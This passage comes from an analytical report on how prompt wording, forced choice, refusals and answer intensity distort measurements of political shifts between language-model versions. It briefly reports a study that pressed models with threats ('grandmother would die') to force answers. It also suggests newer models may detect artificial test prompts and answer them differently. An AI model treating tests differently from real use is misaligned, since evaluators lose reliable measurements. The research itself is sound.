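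They changed each prompt in seven ways that should not affect the answer, and measured consistency as the share of versions that produced a model's most common answer. For example, a model that agrees with a statement under seven of ten phrasings and disagrees under the other three has a consistency of 0.7. The table shows average consistency.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
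|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout and punctuation | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Average consistency over all seven changes was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. Replacing words with synonyms affected both kinds of question almost equally, but changing the spacing, capitals and separators disturbed the opinion answers much more than the factual ones.

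The figures for option order are hard to interpret. The paper describes converting substituted labels back to their original meaning before comparing answers, but does not describe the same step for shuffled options. If the researchers compared letters without converting them, a model that stuck to one answer would look inconsistent because its answer had moved from A to D. This is a real possibility, since consistency was only 0.485 on factual questions, where a competent model should keep choosing the correct option. Excluding the option-order results, the averages are about 0.91 and 0.86, and the gap shrinks from 6 to 5 percentage points.

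The experiment also ran only at temperature zero, which tends to magnify sensitivity to the prompt. Qwen does not fit the general pattern well, since the evidence that prompts affected its answers was stronger for a set of science questions than for the Political Compass Test. Answers to opinion questions are probably more sensitive to the prompt than answers to factual ones, but only modestly.

### Leading questions in open-ended tests

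Wording can influence the results of open-ended tests as well as those of questionnaires with fixed options. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, gave GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 open-ended requests on three policy issues and three armed conflicts. In each request, a user who was neutral or took one of two sides asked for information, an opinion or help with a text.

Chalkidis built half of the requests from templates such as "give me a description of [X]", filling the gap with a stock phrase about the topic. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other half, using real chatbot requests as examples. Three other AI models then rated how far each response leaned to one side, from -2 to +2. On climate change, a negative score meant that the response expressed urgency about the problem.

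When a neutral user asked for information about climate change, GPT-5.4 mini averaged -1.63 on the templated requests and -0.39 on the others. The averages differed by 1.24 points, nearly a third of the scale, even though the model, topic and supposed attitude of the user were the same.

Chalkidis traces most of this gap to the stock phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model apparently took to mean that climate change is serious. He had already rejected a more loaded phrase that mentioned the "severity" of climate change. A phrase about "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" had a similar effect in Ukraine's favour.

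When the user was neutral, the two methods differed by an average of 0.42 points for GPT-5.4 mini across the 18 combinations of topic and task. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85 percent of the total difference, so the problem might hardly have shown up in a study of other topics. When the user took a side, the methods differed by about as much but in no consistent direction. Chalkidis did not check the three judges against human ratings, but this is unlikely to explain the gap because the same judges rated both sets of responses.

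These results come from recent commercial models, so sensitivity to wording is not limited to the small models used in most of the other experiments. They also show that a prompt meant to be neutral can produce much of the lean that researchers then attribute to the model.

### When an effect of wording cancels

All of this evidence concerns a model's score on a test, whereas a shift is the difference between two versions' scores. A leading phrase that pushes both versions one point to the left does not change the difference between them.

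Write S(v, w) for the score of version v under wording w. It can be split into the version's average over all the wordings considered, m(v), and the effect that this wording has on that version, e(v, w):

S(v, w) = m(v) + e(v, w)

The shift measured with one wording is then

S(new, w) − S(old, w) = [m(new) − m(old)] + [e(new, w) − e(old, w)]

The first bracket is the shift averaged over wordings. The second is the error from using only one wording, and it is zero if both versions react to that wording in the same way.

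In one hypothetical case, two versions of a model take an economic test in three wordings. Wording B moves each version's score 0.8 points to the right of its average, and wording C moves each 0.8 points to the left.

| Wording | Old version | New version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | -6.0 | -5.0 | +1.0 |
| B | -5.2 | -4.2 | +1.0 |
| C | -6.8 | -5.8 | +1.0 |
| Average | -6.0 | -5.0 | +1.0 |

Each version's score varies by up to 1.6 points between wordings, but every researcher finds the same one-point shift to the right, whichever wording they use. In a second hypothetical case, the old version answers as before, but the wordings affect the new version differently.

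| Wording | Old version | New version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | -6.0 | -5.0 | +1.0 |
| B | -5.2 | -5.6 | -0.4 |
| C | -6.8 | -7.4 | -0.6 |
| Average | -6.0 | -6.0 | 0.0 |

A researcher who uses only wording A reports the same rightward shift as before. One who uses wording B or C reports a leftward shift, and one who averages all three finds no shift. Running each wording 100 times would not resolve the disagreement, because each result is correct for the wording used.

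How large this error is likely to be depends on how similarly the two versions react. If wording moves each version's score by a typical amount d (a standard deviation), and the correlation between the effects on the two versions is r, the typical error in the shift is

d × √(2(1 − r))

With d at 0.8, the upper end of the range for language, the typical error is 1.13 points if the two versions' reactions are unrelated (r = 0), so wording alone could easily produce a shift of 1.19. If r is 0.9, the typical error falls to 0.36, less than a third of that shift. In a study conducted only in English, d is probably lower than 0.8, which makes the shift harder to attribute to wording.

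### Whether versions react alike

The 2025 factor analysis by Kamal and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. The researchers fine-tuned each of their four models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral, such as mathematics problems and scientific papers. They compared the original models with the fine-tuned ones under all ten phrasings, for a total of 2,693 completed tests. Like many new versions, a fine-tuned model is an existing model with some further training, though it is not a new release.

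If wording effects cancelled, the difference between the original and fine-tuned model would be the same under every phrasing. A statistical test for an interaction between model and phrasing checks whether the difference varies. For Gemma and Mistral, the interaction was significant on both axes, so the measured shift depended on the phrasing. It was not significant on either axis for Falcon, or on the social axis for Llama 3, where the economic axis was borderline (p = 0.051). Wording effects may therefore cancel for some models, but this can't be assumed. The test shows that the shifts differed in size between phrasings, but not whether any of them changed sign.

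In the same experiment, training on neutral text also, unexpectedly, moved the scores about as often as training on political text did. Training on mathematics problems alone changed Llama 3's economic score by 3.2 points. A company could therefore change a model's political score without using any political text, and the shift would be genuine in the sense that the model's answers had changed.

Different models also react differently to changes in a prompt. In the 2026 study by Kamal and colleagues, model families differed significantly in which kinds of prompt change most disturbed their answers. In the experiment by Debevc and colleagues, the preface about the safety filter moved every model's social coordinate in the same direction, but the size of the shift differed between models by as much as 2.5 points. Two successive versions from one company have more in common than Gemma and Qwen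 do, so they probably react more similarly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reacted differently to larger changes in the prompt. In Weber and colleagues' results, GPT-4 was less libertarian than GPT-3.5 by default, but scored 4.9 points further towards the libertarian end when both were asked to play a right libertarian. Assigning a role changes the task, though, so this doesn't show that the two versions would react differently to a paraphrase.

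Deliberate changes by developers could also cause unequal reactions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 resists politically charged prompts better than its predecessors did. Suppose a new version is no longer influenced by leading questions about climate change. On templated prompts like those of Chalkidis, the score might go from -1.63 to about -0.4, which would look like a large move away from the left. On the more natural prompts, where the old version already scored -0.39, the score would barely change. The improvement would be real, but the templated test would overstate how much the answers ordinary users get had changed.

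A version that is better at recognising tests could produce a similar discrepancy. Chalkidis asked people and AI models to rank prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them. Both groups ranked the templated prompts last, but the AI models separated them more sharply from the other prompts and agreed with one another much more than the people did. If newer versions recognise artificial prompts more often and answer them more cautiously, questionnaires will record a shift that does not occur in normal use. Chalkidis did not test whether recognition changes the answers.

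Several studies with different prompts found movement in the same direction. Random differences in how versions react to wording can't easily explain this, because they should push the measured shift left as often as right. A systematic change in how versions react, such as greater resistance to left-leaning cues, could produce this pattern.

### Which shift studies varied their prompts

Weber and colleagues used a single instruction for the Political Compass Test and suggest rephrasing the test items in future work. In a separate experiment, they changed the context by giving the models a personality test before the political one, and the two versions again behaved differently. GPT-3.5's economic score was moderately correlated with its openness score (-0.33), while GPT-4's correlation was close to zero (-0.05).

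Liu, Panwang and Gu used bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the answers already collected. This shows how much the result might vary by chance under the same prompts, but not how much it would change with different wording. Their use of three user accounts does not test wording either. Hedrih reports that Liu, Panwang and Gu acknowledge it is hard to isolate every outside variable that may have contributed to the shift.

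*Changing Tunes* used the same 200 questions every week, so any constant effect of their wording cancels out when weeks are compared. Averaging over 200 questions also limits the influence of an odd reaction to any one of them. But a new version that reacted differently to the general style of the questions could still produce an apparent drift.

Of the four studies that found a rightward shift, only the one by Aksoy and colleagues has a framework that calls for multiple prompts. If these include rewordings of the same task, and the shift appears under each of them, then wording is a much less likely explanation for the shift in the models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. If the prompts differ mainly in the role they assign, as in the earlier study by Weber and colleagues, wording could still explain it.

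Levy Yeyati and colleagues, whose results for GPT-5.2 point in the opposite direction, varied the language and the political role. The Brookings comparison is weaker here because it sets results from a single phrasing beside Rozado's results from many. When the wording changes along with the version, the difference in scores includes the effect of the wording, even if both versions react to it identically.

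A better design would give both versions the same set of wordings and report the shift under each one. This can no longer be done with the snapshots that Weber and colleagues compared, but it would take little computing time for models with public weights. Debevc and colleagues needed about 40 hours on a single data-centre chip for all their direct questionnaire scoring, which covered eight models in 14 languages. The same procedure would work on two successive versions of Gemma or Qwen.

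## What changes when the model need not pick an option

A forced-choice test, however it is worded, leaves no room for refusals, two-sided answers or qualified agreement. Developers have been changing these kinds of replies. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to present more than one side, and the answers in *Changing Tunes* became more hedged over the study's 36 weeks.

Forcing a model to pick an option can distort the measured shift. Suppose two versions of a model answer 100 policy questions in their own words. The old version argues for the left on 60, for the right on 20, and gives both sides on 20. The new version argues for the left on 30, for the right on 10, and gives both sides on 60. The left's lead shrinks from 40 answers to 20, a shift of 20 points to the right. A forced-choice test would make each version pick a side on the questions where it had given both, so the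 measured shift would also depend on those picks.

| Two-sided replies, once forced | Old version | New version | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 40 | 20 | 20 points right |
| Go left three times in four | 50 | 50 | None |
| All go left | 60 | 80 | 20 points left |

A researcher who has only the forced answers cannot tell which row applies.

### The compass test without forcing

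Röttger and colleagues made the standard criticism of forced choice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow*, although Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed the same problem in a small manual test in 2023. Röttger's team found 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass Test to language models, and ten of them pressed the model to choose one of the four options.

To test the effect of requiring a choice, researchers gave ten models the 62 statements with the options listed but no instruction to pick one. Three of the four GPT snapshots never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. The most compliant model, an early Mistral 7B, picked one for 75.8 percent of the statements. In 95 of 100 sampled replies that chose no option, the model said it could not express an opinion. Only 6 of the 100 replies refused to answer, while 63 argued both sides and 22 argued one side. The standard method,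 which requires a choice, therefore mostly suppresses two-sided arguments.

The researchers then added four instructions of increasing force. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest included a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer at least 80.6 percent of the time. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the instructions included threats. The June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 gave almost no valid answers under any of the instructions, and the November snapshot gave the fewest.

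In the comparison by Weber and colleagues, the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 completed the test 100 times. Nobody could have extended their series to the next two snapshots with instructions like these, because there would have been almost nothing to score. Rozado got scores from GPT-4 only by accepting longer replies and asking again when the model declined.

Forced answers also varied with small changes in phrasing. GPT-3.5 scored (-1.5, -1.9) when Röttger and colleagues asked how it "perceives" the statements, and (-3.2, -4.4) when they asked it to "state" its opinion. The 1.7-point economic difference is larger than the gap Weber and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Across ten phrasings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements.

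### Refusal rates that change between versions

Refusals can distort a comparison between two versions if one declines more often than the other or declines different questions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the instruction "Pick the best single option". GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of the questions in March and 22.1 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times.

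On a question about America's future importance in the world, the March version of GPT-4 predicted a decline, while the June version called the question subjective and said it had no personal opinions. Reluctance to give opinions may not explain the whole drop in answers, because the June version was also worse at following simple formatting instructions. In a separate exercise, the March version put its answer in square brackets as instructed in 99.5 percent of cases. The June version did so in 0.5 percent, and most of its failures came from changing the capitalisation.

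A political score for GPT-4 would have rested on about 1,470 answers in March and about 333 in June. Let r be the share of questions a version answers, and p the share of those answers that lean left. If nothing is known about the unanswered questions, the left-leaning share over the whole questionnaire could be anywhere from

rp to rp + (1 − r)

If 60 percent of the answers leaned left in both months, the range would be 59 to 61 percent for March but 13 to 91 percent for June. A study that scored only the answers given would report 60 percent for both months and find no change.

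These are worst cases, and refusals may resemble the answers a model gives. But more recent models also decline selectively. In *Framing the Narrative*, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered survey questions after reading a short description of the user. At the first request, it declined 17.9 percent of all the questions and 72 percent of those about abortion. It declined more often for users described as conservative (25.5 percent) than for those described as liberal (16.2 percent). Its answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.62 points on a five-point scale, but the worst-case range for that difference is -0.05 to 1.15.

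Without a description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating on only 59 of the study's 122 survey questions. For the rest, it mostly wrote an overview of the issue, and a higher word limit did not help. GPT-6 Luna eventually rated every question.

A newer version can refuse fewer questions than an older one. When questions came with a description of the user, Llama 3.1 8B refused 29.7 percent at the first request, and the later Llama 4 Scout refused 7.8 percent. The two models differ greatly in size, so the cause is unclear. A left-right comparison between them would cover more questions for Llama 4 Scout, and the added questions would be the contentious ones that Llama 3.1 8B tended to avoid.

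### Dilemmas with more than two options

Moral tests have the same limitation when they offer only two outcomes. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two more options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something from each side, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in a new principle or someone the original options left out. About half of the dilemmas came from film plots, and the rest from situations that an AI system might face at work. Fifteen models and a group of people judged the dilemmas with and without the added options.

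Compromise was the most popular choice among the participants and most of the models. Adding the new options also changed which values the choices expressed. In the film dilemmas, the share of GPT-5's choices that reflected freedom fell by 7.1 percentage points and the share that reflected wisdom rose by 8.4. Among the participants, freedom fell by only 0.8 points and wisdom rose by 5.8. A two-option test would have made freedom seem more important to GPT-5 than it did when the model had more options.

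How often the models chose the new options depended heavily on who wrote them. People wrote the options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

| Who chose | Human-written alternatives | GPT-5-written alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Average of all 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The two sets of alternatives belong to different dilemmas, so the content may explain some of the gap. However, the participants showed almost no gap. Models probably favour text written in a model's style. The instructions also stressed ethics, feasibility and resolving conflict, which may have encouraged compromise.

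Choi and colleagues did not set out to compare versions, but their figures on agreement with the participants can be used to calculate how often each model went outside the two original options. GPT-4o did so in 56 percent of the dilemmas and GPT-5 in 66 percent. For Claude, the rate fell from 66 percent with Sonnet 4 to 59 percent with Sonnet 4.5. A two-option test like the Moral Machine cannot detect these changes between versions.

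### Whether forcing exaggerates a lean or weakens it

Evidence conflicts on whether forced choice always exaggerates a model's lean by the same amount, partly because "unforced" means something different in each experiment. If the exaggeration were constant, researchers could correct for it.

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the four options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about each statement, for example in a blog post. The models still had to take a clear stance, so the experiment tested free writing more than the freedom to stay neutral. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels for at least 99 percent of a sample of 200 texts.

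GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. Going by the reported percentages, 4 of GPT-3.5's 6 switches on economic statements were moves to the right, as were 7 of Mistral's 10. These moves may have little to do with economics. The statements a left-leaning model agrees with are mostly left-wing, so its score will tend to move right if it becomes less inclined to agree with statements in general. Röttger and colleagues mention a related finding by Hartmann and colleagues that GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when the statements were negated.

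On the social axis, 11 of GPT-3.5's 13 switches and 9 of Mistral's 13 were towards the libertarian end. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, in which agreeing is the authoritarian answer to only 12 of 43 social statements. One of the two research groups may have reversed the sign. If Debevc and colleagues did, a habit of choosing "strongly disagree" would make a model look more libertarian, not more authoritarian.

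Debevc and colleagues also had models write freely, but used a different second step. The models responded to each statement in English, and the researchers then added a cue such as "Final answer key:" and read off the probabilities of the four options. This method placed even hedged answers on the four-point scale. When the text stated an explicit position, the option chosen afterwards matched it 95 percent of the time, though only 75.3 percent for the smallest Gemma.

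Models scored further left and more libertarian when they did not have to pick an option than when they chose one directly. The average differences were 0.65 points on the economic axis and 0.72 on the social axis. For Qwen models that reasoned step by step before answering, they were 1.91 and 1.54. But the two experiments had only 12 prompts per model in common, and the uncertainty ranges for ordinary free writing include zero.

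A larger comparison within the free-writing experiment suggests that reasoning has a smaller effect. Averaged over the default setting and five political roles, the Qwen models scored 0.33 points further left on economics with reasoning on than with it off. The two conditions also differed in other sampling settings. If the effect extends to commercial models, it could hide part of a rightward shift when the new version reasons by default and the old one does not.

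Other researchers disagree just as much about whether forcing a choice inflates or understates a model's lean, according to the review in Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that survey answers became close to random after they corrected for the order and labels of the options, so a forced test would understate any real lean. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural effects grew when they removed the fixed options. Didenko and colleagues count this as evidence that forcing inflates scores, but the effects were weaker with the fixed options. A spot check of GPT-4 gives better support for inflation, since five of its six free answers favoured neither side. So does the rerun of the Washington Post test, in which looser instructions produced far fewer one-sided answers.

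Differences in scoring partly reconcile these findings. Free answers look milder than forced ones when a two-sided reply counts as neutral. When the researcher converts every reply into agreement or disagreement, the score omits hedging, as it does with forced answers, and the remaining difference between free and forced answers comes from how writing an argument affects the model's choice.

Moore and colleagues, also cited in the review, found models fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open-ended questions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on similar grounds, because Rozado's models leaned the same way on many different tests. But all 11 of his tests were questionnaires that mapped replies to listed answers. Their agreement shows that the lean does not depend on one set of statements, but it does not show whether the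 lean would also appear in free text.

The most direct recent comparison is in *Framing the Narrative*. Across seven open-weight models, scores from multiple-choice questions and free text had a correlation of 0.58, so each accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The two scores fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 percent of matched cases. A forced-choice score is therefore a fair guide to which side a model takes in free text, but it poorly predicts how far the model leans. The link may be even weaker for personal values. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of open-weight models in which the rankings of values from a questionnaire and from free text had a median correlation of 0.04.

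Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible options and varied the role, topic, language and temperature. Scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. If that holds for two versions of one model, the direction of a shift is more reliable than its size. However, the exact order was less stable than the broad one, and successive versions often have similar scores. The models also had to pick an option every time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order would be the same in free-text answers.

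### Questionnaire scores and behaviour in use

People mostly care about a model's politics because it may affect what the model does for them. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested that connection with 26 models. Each model took three political questionnaires ten times, under instructions that were strict even for forced choice. The researchers told the model that the test was "NOT about your personal beliefs" and to return only a code for its answer. One questionnaire has a neutral option, but they told the model not to use it by default.

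The same models then labelled the political slant of about 1,000 news articles on a seven-step scale from far left to far right. On average, they placed articles 0.26 steps further left than a consensus of organisations that monitor media bias. They correctly labelled 19.2 percent of far-left articles but only 2.1 percent of far-right ones, which they often labelled moderate.

A model's economic score did not predict its errors on economic news. The correlation was 0.065, so the score explained 0.4 percent of the variation. This is a reason not to assume that a shift in a model's position on the compass changes how it handles political material, but the evidence is limited. Nearly all the models were in the libertarian-left quadrant, so their scores varied little, which makes a relationship harder to detect. If the calculation used one data point per model, the true correlation could plausibly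 be anywhere from about -0.33 to 0.44. A model could also label other people's articles accurately and still slant its own answers to political questions.

Results from the questionnaires did not match closely either. Economic scores on the Political Compass Test and SapplyValues had a correlation of 0.55. The compass's social axis was almost unrelated to SapplyValues' measure of attitudes to authority (0.05), but models with more authoritarian compass scores tended to be less culturally progressive (-0.64). A newer version that scores as more authoritarian on the compass may therefore have become more traditional about culture without becoming more supportive of state power.

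Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans read the replies and rate their slant. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's.

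The researchers also prompted models to take a neutral stance. Readers saw less bias in these answers, rated them as better and said they trusted them more. The neutral answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. On the death penalty, for example, a Google model's answer included strong arguments from both sides and a note that states remain divided. The instruction changed the slant that people perceived without any change of model version. If a developer built the same instruction into its next release, users would notice a move to the centre that a forced-choice test might not detect.

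Perceived slant has its own weakness. As Hall acknowledges, readers may find an accurate answer biased or a misleading one neutral.

The most realistic evidence comes from people's own ChatGPT accounts. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 users in five states with close Senate races from October 31 to November 3, 2026, just before the US midterm elections. A browser extension asked each person's ChatGPT about candidates, the administration, voting and local election news. It asked every question twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from -3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans).

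ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. In Convovo's test, which used the developer interface and required a single name, GPT-6.1 Sol had recommended a Democrat three times out of four. That result alone would have been badly misleading about the advice users were getting.

Memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The shift was clearest for Democrats on requests for voting advice and for Republicans on local news. Questionnaires sent through a developer interface miss this small effect because they start from an empty chat. A new version that used memory more heavily could move further left for some users and further right for others without changing its questionnaire score.

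About a week after the election, from November 11 to 14, Princeton CITP repeated the audit with 167 users and put some questions into the past tense. ChatGPT now named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 voting-advice answers (5.5 percent), equally often with memory on and off. Before the election, 78 percent of answers to such questions had cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information. Afterwards, none did. The researchers could not tell whether the end of the election or the past tense had caused the change.

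Most of the 34 answers favoured Democrats. Convovo's test therefore poorly predicted how often ChatGPT would pick a candidate, but it did indicate which party ChatGPT would usually favour when it picked one. Restraint and political lean can also change separately. Voting-advice answers moved from an average of 0.60 points away from neutral to 0.76, while answers to a repeated set of news questions barely changed, from -0.93 before the election to -0.92 after it.

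## Whether the answers changed sides or only became milder

Each answer on a four-option questionnaire has a direction (agree or disagree) and an intensity (strongly or mildly). The Political Compass Test combines the two in one number. If a left-leaning model replaces "strongly agree" with "agree" throughout, its economic score moves to the right, even though it still takes the same side on every statement.

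GPT-4's answers may only have become milder than GPT-3.5's. In Weber and colleagues' counts, strong answers made up 31 percent of GPT-3.5's answers to the compass test and 3 percent of GPT-4's. On the Big Five personality test, the outermost options fell from 29 percent of answers to none. Personality items have no political left or right, so GPT-4 probably avoided strong options whatever the subject.

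Both sets of counts appear to pool the 100 default runs per version with 400 runs in which the model played a political role. The raw data are public, so anyone could count the default runs separately.

### One answer sheet, scored twice

How far milder answers move the score depends on the weight of each option. If the four options were equally spaced, a mild answer would count a third as much as a strong one, and 18 mild left-wing answers would bring the economic score only to about -3.3. GPT-4 could then have reached -5.40 only by giving many strong answers.

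However, the options are not equally spaced. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) scores the test with a table of option weights from earlier research. For "The rich are too highly taxed", the weights are -7 for strongly disagree, -5 for disagree, 0 for agree and 1 for strongly agree. The economic coordinate is the sum of the 18 weights, divided by 8, plus 0.38. With these weights, the average distance between strongly disagree and strongly agree is 1.11 points, the same as with the scoring rule that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed.

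On an average economic statement, changing a strong left-wing answer to a mild one moves the score by 0.22 points. Changing a mild left-wing answer to a mild right-wing one moves it by 0.67, three times as much. A model that gives the left-wing answer to all 18 statements therefore scores -10 if every answer is strong and -6.00 if every answer is mild. On the social axis, a model that always gives the libertarian answer scores -10 and -5.49 respectively.

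Suppose a model strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with every economic statement. It takes the right-wing side on two, agreeing that inflation matters more than unemployment and that people who can pay should have access to better medical care, and the left-wing side on the rest. The table compares its score with those of two possible successors.

| Answer sheet | Left-wing answers | Strong answers | Economic score |
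|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | -7.87 |
| Same sides, all mild | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 | -4.87 |
| Three statements change sides, all strong | 13 of 18 | 18 of 18 | -4.87 |

The first successor gives a milder answer to every question but stays on the same side each time. The second answers as strongly as the original but has switched to the right-wing side on protectionism, subsidies for theatres and museums, and public funding for broadcasters. Both have moved exactly three points to the right, so the coordinate alone doesn't show which kind of change occurred.

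On the social axis, agreeing is the authoritarian answer to 31 of the 43 statements, such as the one in favour of the death penalty. Under the weights, a model that strongly disagreed with everything would score -4.36. Debevc and colleagues give this figure as +4.36, which appears to be an error. With the sign corrected, a successor that kept GPT-3.5's politics but picked the first option on one statement in ten would move only 0.17 points towards the authoritarian end, not 1.04. A habit of picking the first option is therefore an even weaker explanation for GPT-4's social shift than it seemed.

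### How much of GPT-4's shift was softening

The same weights give a rough estimate of how much of GPT-4's shift could come from milder answers. Softening every answer on a wholly left-wing sheet moves the economic score by 4.0 points and the social score by 4.51. Softening 28 percent of them, to match the drop from 31 to 3 percent, would move the economic score by about 1.12 points and the social score by about 1.26.

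| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Expected from fewer strong answers | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| Left over for changes of side | 0.07 | 0.08 |

On this estimate, milder answers explain nearly the whole shift on both axes. The calculation assumes that the pooled counts also hold for the default runs, and that all of GPT-3.5's strong answers in those runs were left-wing or libertarian. If a few were right-wing or authoritarian, softening them would have moved the score the opposite way, and milder answers would explain somewhat less of the shift.

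The first assumption is more doubtful. Playing a role tends to make models more emphatic. Debevc and colleagues found that the largest Gemma 3 gave strong answers to 61 percent of economic statements by default, but to between 82 and 94 percent when it played someone from a corner of the political compass. If GPT-3.5 behaved the same way, fewer than 31 percent of its default answers were strong, and softening accounts for less of the shift.

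However, GPT-3.5's economic score of -6.59 is further left than mild answers alone can reach, so some of its default answers must have been strong. With average weights, the minimum is about 15 percent. Even at that minimum, softening explains about 0.5 of the 1.19 points if 3 percent of GPT-4's answers were strong. GPT-4 changing sides on about one economic statement would account for the remaining 0.7 points.

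When both models played a left libertarian, GPT-4 scored about as far left on economics as GPT-3.5, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4's answers were as strong. Eighteen mild left-wing answers score -6.00, so GPT-4 could have reached its -6.11 with hardly any strong answers by taking the left-wing side every time. GPT-3.5 may have reached a similar score with stronger but less consistent answers.

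Milder answers can't be the only difference between the versions. When playing an authoritarian-right respondent, GPT-4 scored further from the centre than GPT-3.5 on both axes even though it rarely chose a strong option, so it must have taken the assigned side more consistently. In two other roles, GPT-4 scored on the opposite side of the social axis from GPT-3.5, which milder answers alone would be unlikely to cause. GPT-4 was therefore both milder and better at playing roles, but only the milder answers would move its default score towards the centre.

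### Measuring direction and intensity separately

Debevc and colleagues measure separately how extreme a model's answers are and which side they fall on. For each statement, they take the model's most probable option. Extremeness is the share of statements for which that option is one of the two outer ones. Directional agreement is the share for which it points in a chosen direction. For a model without a role, that direction is left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis. A model that ignores the statements scores 50 percent on both measures.

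These measures show what changes when a model is told to answer as a centrist. The table gives the results on the economic axis for the two largest models in each family.

| Model | Strong answers, default | Strong answers, as centrist | Left-wing answers, default | Left-wing answers, as centrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 19% | 61% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 21% | 71% | 64% |
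| Qwen 3 14B | 74% | 53% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 41% | 67% | 64% |

All four models became much milder but changed direction very little. On the social axis, the largest Gemma's strong answers fell from 57 to 26 percent, while its libertarian answers went from 70 to 71 percent. These changes came from an instruction rather than a new version, but developers who train a model to sound balanced might also get one that takes the same sides more mildly.

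The small change in direction still matters because an answer that crosses from one side to the other changes the score so much. For the largest Gemma, the drop in left-wing answers from 71 to 64 percent accounts for about 0.8 points on the economic axis. The much larger drop in strong answers accounts for about the same, assuming that strong answers were equally common on both sides. So about half of the movement came from answers changing sides, although the percentages alone suggest that almost all of it was softening.

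### Whether newer models are generally milder

Some recent models also avoid strong answers in other surveys. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which tests how well models can stand in for survey respondents, people chose an extreme option 27 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 2.4 percent. Every model tested chose the midpoint at least as often as people did. GPT-5.4 mini's rate is close to the 3 percent that Weber and colleagues found for GPT-4, though the questionnaires differ.

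Mildness can distort comparisons with human values too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) measures how closely models' answers match those of social groups across Europe, and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Mistral model tend towards middle answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that always answers 0.5 is 0.1 away from someone who answers 0.6 and 0.5 away from someone who answers 1. It therefore seems to share the values of people who answer mildly, although it has expressed no values. To measure this effect, the study scores an artificial respondent that always picks the centre. If a new version of a model answers more mildly than the old one, the group it matches best could change for the same reason.

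The trend towards milder answers may not extend to all of OpenAI's later models. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the compass test without assigning them a political role, four times in each of three languages. In English, the economic scores were -5.65, -5.68 and -5.71, so they did not shift to the right. The social scores became more libertarian, from -3.87 to -5.28 and then -6.09. These figures are better evidence of the models' default positions than the group's earlier averages, which included answers given in several political roles.

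GPT-5.2's social score is below -5.49, the lowest score that mild answers alone can produce, so it must have answered at least about four of the 43 social statements strongly. In French, its economic score was -7.43, which requires strong answers to at least five of the 18 economic statements. GPT-5.2 might give fewer strong answers under other instructions, because this study asked for a number from 0 to 3, and a model may choose a 3 more readily than it writes "strongly agree".

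The answers could have changed even though the three economic scores are nearly identical. GPT-5.2 could have become milder on some statements and moved left on others, with the two changes cancelling out.

### Whether a milder answer is a political change

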